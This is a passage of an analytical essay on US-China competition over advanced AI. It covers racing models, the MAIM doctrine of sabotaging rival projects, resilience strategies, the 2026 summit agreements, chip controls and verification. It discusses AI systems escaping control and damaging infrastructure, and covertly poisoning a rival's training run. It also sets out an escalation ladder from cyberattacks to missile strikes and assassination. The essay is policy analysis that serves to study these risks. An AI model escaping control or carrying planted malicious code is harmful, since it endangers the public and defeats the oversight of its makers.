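Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the United States and its partners to slow the development of the most powerful AI. He also wants to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", to give them "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively", according to CBS News. A company or country that is far ahead can spend months on safety tests, but one whose rival is a week behind may feel that it doesn't have time.

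The American government gives the simpler reason that leadership in AI is critical to economic and national power. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Supporters of this view can point to the 1930s, when restraint did not satisfy Hitler. If China would use a decisive advantage to dominate other countries, American restraint could produce the outcome it was meant to prevent.

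The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports this case. Suppose the winner takes all and the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both sides behave the same way. The leader will then pause even against a racing rival once *C* exceeds about 1.4, compared with 8.9 when the two states are level. But the state behind becomes more willing to race, and will do so against a pausing leader unless *C* is above about 3.6, compared with 1.6 when they are level. If *C* is 2, two equal states could agree to pause, but with this large a gap the leader pauses and the other races.

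### The case that racing creates the danger

The most prominent objection to racing is that it frightens the rival into racing too. When Amodei called for a large democratic lead, China's foreign ministry replied that "narratives of threat" disrupted the global governance of AI. Rendall and colleagues think that China is not yet determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. They warn that the United States might lose a race, and that humanity could lose control of AI altogether. They also think fear of a shifting balance of power could cause a war, especially if governments automate more of their nuclear decisions.

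*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) criticises the case for racing using that case's own assumptions, which are that states seek security rather than conquest and understand how powerful superintelligence could be. If these assumptions hold, the other side also has a strong reason to race or attack. An American who thinks the United States could never accept a Chinese decisive advantage should not expect China to accept an American one. *Against racing to AGI* adds that efforts to deter each other's projects would slow both countries down.

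Supporters of a lead can answer that China has its own reasons to build powerful AI and would do so whatever Americans said. They are probably right about ordinary competition, since AI is useful for making money and running an army. The argument is less convincing for a sprint to superintelligence, because China's decision to start one would depend much more on what it feared from the United States. A government could get much of the breathing room that Amodei wants by using its lead to proceed more cautiously. If it instead treats every gain as a reason to go faster, it risks provoking China without gaining any extra safety.

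### Where the nuclear comparison holds and fails

Competition over AI resembles the nuclear rivalry. A government cannot be sure what its rival will do with a new capability. It may be tempted to act before the rival has it, as some Americans were before the Soviet and Chinese bomb tests. Its officials can overestimate how fast the capability is developing and how willing the rival is to use it. Each side could also suffer terribly from a war that neither wants.

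The differences are at least as important:

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | Satellites can count silos, and inspectors can count warheads. | Outsiders can see buildings and chips, but not easily what the computers are doing. |
| Civilian use | A warhead has almost none. | The same system may write software, design drugs and plan attacks. |
| Who builds it | Governments, or contractors working for them. | In the United States, mostly private companies that sell to the public. |
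| Protection for the weaker side | A small force that survives an attack can still retaliate. | A weaker AI may offer no equivalent, though existing nuclear weapons still deter invasion. |
| How disaster could start | People have to launch the weapons, even if they do so by mistake. | A system could escape control without either government deciding to attack. |

Tan's model of the AI race leaves out nuclear weapons, so the follower cannot retaliate and loses everything. If Fearon is right, the follower still has its missiles and can expect to keep its territory and some of the benefits. In Tan's equations, this means a larger *S*, which reduces the pressure to deploy a dangerous system. Strong nuclear deterrence could therefore make the AI race safer, provided leaders believe it still works.

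Nuclear deterrence offers no help against an AI that nobody controls, because its makers' threats to destroy cities might not affect what it does. Cruz's preference for American killer robots makes sense only if the robots obey the people who built them. Otherwise the United States and China face the same danger from an American accident as from a Chinese one, so each has a selfish reason to want the other's AI to be safe. Schelling's business partner paid for the other man's padlock for a similar reason. But governments may be slower to share what they know about controlling AI, since an AI that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to an army.

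## Proposals and agreements to keep an AI rivalry from becoming a war

Researchers and diplomats have suggested three ways to keep fear of a rival's AI from leading to war. One is to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to overwhelming power, so that nobody tries to build one. Another is to prepare a country to survive even if its rival gets ahead. The third is for the rivals to promise restraint and find ways to check that each keeps its promises.

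### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang argued for threats of sabotage. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. They expect that any great power would act if a rival were building superintelligence. The rival might use it to dominate other states and end their independence, or might lose control of it, which might kill their people.

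The threat would work roughly like this:

1. Each government spies on the other's AI projects. Security at most labs is remarkably lax, according to Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.
2. It says what it will not tolerate. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems.
3. If the rival goes ahead anyway, the government begins with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, the long computations that produce a new model.
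4. If those fail, it damages data centres or their power supply, at first through sabotage and eventually with missiles.

Oscar Delaney adds worse possibilities, including the assassination of leading researchers and a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. He thinks China would be far less likely to take the more extreme steps than to launch cyberattacks.

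MAIM relies mostly on deterrence by denial, in which a state that expects to lose its project has less reason to start it. Suppose a superintelligence project costs 20, has an even chance of success and would be worth 100 if it succeeded, for an average gain of 30. If rivals would wreck it 70% of the time, the chance of success falls to 15% and the average result is a loss of 5, so a government would do better not to start it. The threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

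But the threat of sabotage only deters a state if the project costs a lot compared with what the state would gain from success. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects to the proposal on the grounds, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged. If the project in the example cost 5 instead of 20, the government would still gain 10 on average, and it would go ahead.

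The threat is weaker still if the government expects its rival to carry on. Suppose the government would lose 50 if its rival got superintelligence first. It would then lose 50 by stopping and an average of 47.5 by racing, even with the original loss of 20 and the same risk of sabotage. A threat of sabotage is therefore much more likely to work if the state making it also holds back. Delaney thinks China might agree to this, because a government frightened enough to attack American data centres would probably also accept limits on its own.

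Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races regardless. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and by refusing to negotiate it would show others what it intended.

Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates give about a 25% chance of the outcome MAIM's supporters hope for, in which China attacks and the United States backs down. They also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which makes a dangerous confrontation about two-thirds as likely as the hoped-for outcome.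 Such a confrontation need not mean war, since the United States might answer with cyberattacks of its own. All of these numbers are one analyst's guesses.

### Where the threat could fail

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence is effective partly because it has an obvious trigger, since everyone knows when a nuclear weapon has exploded. AI development has no equally clear trigger. Companies already use AI in their research, so a fully automated lab could develop through many small changes, and Delaney points out that the United States could keep each step too small to provoke an attack. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, also treats a clearly communicated red line as part of deterrence and finds that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stability.

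Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example, Russian aircraft flying near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew NATO never would.

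In both examples, however, the people responsible know they are doing something hostile. Pilots know when they cross a border. But a lab that gives its AI systems a little more freedom may not think it has threatened China, while Chinese officials may see the change as the start of a bid for dominance. Vague limits are riskier when the two sides might disagree about whether anyone has crossed them.

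Poor information would make this worse. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats the earlier RAND critique's warning that each side would watch the other's work "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence for the poor visibility. They are right that the uncertainty would exist without MAIM. But a false sign of a breakthrough becomes much more dangerous if governments plan to attack when they see one. Officers assigned to look for such signs may find them as readily as the KGB officers who counted lighted windows in London.

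The researcher David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a government that wants to be sure of stopping a recursion would have to attack before it begins, based on weaker evidence.

The critics also doubt that non-nuclear attacks could do enough damage, but a saboteur may not need to hit every target. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. An attacker could also hide malicious code in a training run, or claim to have done so, and leave the victim unable to trust its own model. A country could protect itself by spreading its AI work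 over many sites, but the extra time and money needed would slow that work down. Sabotage therefore looks feasible for now, but a country that expects it has good reason to make it harder.

Delaney mentions that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so American leaders might mistake a real one for a bluff. To solve this, MAIM's supporters would have the attacker escalate slowly, with cyberattacks long before missiles, so that each step shows the attacker is serious and leaves time to negotiate. But each step also gives the victim a reason to retaliate. AI computers may serve the armed forces and the wider economy as well as researchers, so an attack that China meant to be limited could look like the start of a war. Delaney suggests that MAIM's supporters should want companies to build data centres far from military bases and cities.

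Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor. But both governments could make that argument, since each might regard its own research as ordinary and its rival's as a bid for total dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That example doesn't help their case much, because the bombing damaged the programme but a second war followed. Unlike China or the United States, Iran also could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

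The proposal comes with other policies that China would probably find threatening. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the plan to general readers, recommends that the United States expand its ability to launch cyberattacks, track AI chips as carefully as uranium and strengthen its own chip industry. The article accepts that Xi or Putin might sabotage American projects for the same reasons. But a Chinese official could reasonably read the proposal as a plan to stay ahead of China and attack if China caught up.

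Delaney concludes that the threat would restrain both countries only if American projects remained open to Chinese spying and sabotage, and suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want labs to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. An American president would find that hard to defend, particularly since weak security also helps thieves who want to copy and misuse a model.

Some sabotage will probably happen whatever anyone recommends, because intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals' AI and prepare attacks on their data centres. A public doctrine that ends in missile strikes is harder to justify. In Root's game-theory models for RAND, adding possible preemptive strikes strengthened the incentives to compete and made the rivalry less stable. The best argument for MAIM is that frightened governments may attack anyway, so it is better for them to discuss limits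 beforehand, but they can do that without threatening to bomb each other.

### Preparing to survive a rival's lead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest making it less frightening to be behind in AI. They draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. To "ride out" a nuclear attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond. Under their strategy, the United States would mainly make its AI industry and the systems it depends on harder to disrupt, and develop ways to counter new weapons that rivals build with AI.

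In AGI Rideout, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course advanced AI takes, and to keep as many options as possible for later. Their strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down. A government protected in this way would have less to fear from a Chinese breakthrough and less reason to attack to prevent one. China would also have less to gain by attacking it.

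Mazarr has a similar plan, called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States would hide, disperse and protect its data centres, strengthen its power grid and other essential services, and train people to cope with disruption. It would keep investing in AI so as not to fall far behind. Mazarr also asks the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, which Frelinger and Mueller's summary does not include. He argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace held when neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on striking first.

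His plan depends on progress being gradual. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with years of testing and manufacturing between a discovery and its use. A country that falls behind in one field would then have time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion could instead put one country far ahead of everyone else. Backup generators and better software would be little help against a rival with weapons that nobody else understood. But that rival would still have to overcome other countries' nuclear forces, so a country would be better off having protected those forces and their communications.

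Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, offers a more selfish reason to prepare. He expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, from leaked secrets to damaged infrastructure, so a country's success will depend on what it gains after subtracting the losses they cause. Suppose one country starts using advanced AI two years before a more careful rival. Both gain 100 units a year from it, but the early country loses 40 a year to accidents and the careful one loses 10. The careful country's total net gain matches the early country's six years after the early country started, and then exceeds it. A government that believes this has less reason to panic when it is second. However, the argument assumes that the leader doesn't use those six years to prevent its rival from catching up.

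China might not see these preparations as defensive. Weapons that counter Chinese drones or missiles could also help an American attack succeed, just as even a weak missile defence becomes more useful after a first strike has left fewer missiles to stop. Repairing software, protecting hospitals and storing spare transformers should cause little alarm, because they would be worth doing even if China posed no threat.

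Protecting data centres falls in between. It threatens nobody directly, but it takes away China's ability to stop an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. They write that if a state did so and also refused transparency and negotiation, its rivals would have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. That inference is too quick, because a government might also bury its computers after reading that its rivals plan to bomb them.

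The period when the United States is still building its defences could be the most dangerous. If China thought it could sabotage American data centres this year but not in three years' time, it would have a motive to act now, as a declining state does in the commitment problem. The United States could reduce this danger by starting with measures that protect ordinary life and by telling China what it was doing. It might even help China protect its own power grid against accidents, since an accidental blackout that looked like an American cyberattack would endanger both countries.

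### Simulations of the rivalry

RAND has also built a game, Breakwater, to study when a government might attack a rival's AI programme, and describes it in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). In the game, the United States and China compete over AI, and either might use cyberattacks, military force or other measures outside normal peacetime practice to secure its own lead or to stop the other from reaching AGI first. The designers wanted to learn when players would choose such attacks, how players' beliefs about the speed of AI progress affected the risks they took, and what calmed or worsened the competition over time.

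RAND describes its lessons so far from early plays of Breakwater as initial observations and hypotheses, so they offer ideas to test but can't yet show which policies would keep the peace. Breakwater's question about beliefs is a good one because players in other RAND exercises wanted a more aggressive response if they thought the first country's lead would last. If that also holds over a longer competition, persuading leaders that a lead can be temporary might do as much for peace as new weapons or defences.

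*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis exercise with American and Chinese participants, which Swaine helped to organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The participants faced no real danger, so the exercise is weak evidence of how either government would act in a crisis. But it is a reason not to rely on small acts of sabotage to communicate, or to assume that China will recognise a defensive measure as defensive.

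### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have started to reassure each other, so far mostly in general terms. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) calls the agreement modest but says it could be a foundation for others.

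The promise was easy to make because no leader wants to hand this decision to a machine, so it is weak evidence of either side's intentions. It also covers only the final decision. A president with six minutes to choose from a list that a computer wrote would still be deciding, but with much less control than the promise suggests.

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 on an AI dialogue and incident channel, but Berkowitz notes that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, and described the Chinese statement about it as light on details. Trump ruled out slowing American AI development. He said the United States was ahead by at least a year and added, "I'm not looking to open it up."

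Such a channel could be valuable if, for example, an American AI system got out of control and began to damage Chinese power stations. Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But a government that had ordered one would say the same thing, so the message would be more convincing if it came with help that an attacker would not give, such as the technical details needed to shut the system out. As with the hotline of 1963, the two governments would do best to agree on how to use the channel before they need it.

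On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, which he counted among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The understanding goes further than the one in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree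 on human control of military SI*.

Without a text, it is hard to say what the two leaders agreed to. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying both that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may be too slow. The first rule might forbid that setting. Under the second, a navy could keep using it and perhaps automate a good deal more, depending on what counts as major. China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported more vaguely that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

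Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them make decisions faster than their enemies. He warned that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also said experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. This year, American commanders nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. They would have satisfied a rule that only required humans to be involved. A better rule might specify what those humans have to check and how much time they should have to do it.

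After returning to Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. The announcement was still a notable change for a president who has argued that regulation would help China win.

### The chip restrictions of November 2026

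On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips. The new rules also apply to foreign data centres, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. China could respond by limiting exports of the rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs. Its suspension of an export ban on three of these minerals, gallium, germanium and antimony, was due to expire later that month.

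The United States has allowed the chip company Nvidia to sell China some processors, such as the H200, under licence. Trump said after the summit that he wanted China to get only "older chips".

Supporters of the restrictions see them as a peaceful way to keep a lead. Training and running powerful AI takes enormous numbers of chips, so a country with fewer chips will find it harder to build dangerous weapons with AI. The United States may also have more time to make its own systems safe. Restrictions are far less dangerous than sabotage, because refusing an export licence doesn't kill anyone and Washington can reverse the decision if relations improve.

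But the restrictions may give China less reason to wait and copy American models. Delaney points out that China might not be able to compete even with the same models if it has too few chips to run them. A Chinese leader who believed this might see sabotage as the only way to keep up. There is no sign that China has reached that conclusion, and Xi responded to the latest rules with unusual warmth toward Trump, including a hug at the airport.

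The timing also shows how little the new agreements limit the wider competition. Bessent's department helped draft the chip rules while he was negotiating the incident channel. These policies don't necessarily contradict each other, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline while building thousands of missiles. But the rules give Chinese officials a reason to doubt American assurances, because a country that says it only wants AI to be safe may have other aims if it also tries to stop its rival from having much of it.

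### What either side could check

A firmer agreement would probably need a way to catch cheating, which is harder with AI than with missiles. The table shows four things the United States and China might agree to limit.

| Possible limit | What the other side could check | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Sales records, and devices that report where a chip is | Smuggle chips, or make them in secret |
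| Size of data centres | Buildings, power lines and heat, from satellites | Spread the work over many smaller sites |
| Training more powerful models | What the chips are running, if inspectors can get in | Disguise the work, or do it between inspections |
| Letting AI order attacks | Written procedures and military exercises | Change the software afterward |

Chips and data centres are the most promising targets for verification. Hendrycks and Khoja point to early work on confirming the location of chips and on using AI to help inspect data centres. Chips are physical objects that few factories can make, and very large data centres are hard to hide. American restrictions on chip sales could make verification harder in the long run. As Trump said, China will make its own chips if the United States does not sell it any, and American officials know much less about those.

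A limit on what the chips do would be harder to enforce. Suppose a country has 50 large data centres and secretly uses five of them to train a forbidden model. If inspectors choose a different one at random each month, they have a 76% chance of visiting at least one of the five within a year. But if the training takes only three months and leaves no trace, they make just three visits in that time and the chance falls to 28%. They would also have to recognise the forbidden work when they saw it. Somebody can copy a finished model and move it to another building in hours, whereas extra warheads on a missile will usually still be there next month.

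Inspections could also give away secrets. An AI program might protect them by examining the work in a data centre and reporting only whether it broke the rules, much as covers over warheads protected secrets under New START. Both governments would first have to trust the program. Trump's refusal to open up American AI suggests that Washington is not ready to let Chinese inspectors in, and China has long resisted inspections of its nuclear forces.

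A promise to keep humans in control of weapons is hard to verify. From outside, an attack that a general ordered looks the same as one that a computer ordered, or one that a general approved without reading. The promise may still hold for nuclear weapons, because each leader has selfish reasons to keep the decision to use them. It is less likely to hold for drones and cyberattacks, where an army that waits for human approval could lose to one that does not.

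Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to remain possible as a form of enforcement because, in their view, wary rivals would accept a halt in AI development only if they could detect and stop cheating. Delaney also thinks any mutual slowdown needs verification to be stable, since each side will otherwise be tempted to break out first. He recommends research on verification methods regardless of whether one supports MAIM. Such research takes time, and a government that starts only after deciding it wants an agreement may have no reliable method to offer.

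The incident channel needs none of this, because officials in Washington and Beijing could send each other a test message every day, and each side would know by the next morning if the other had stopped answering.
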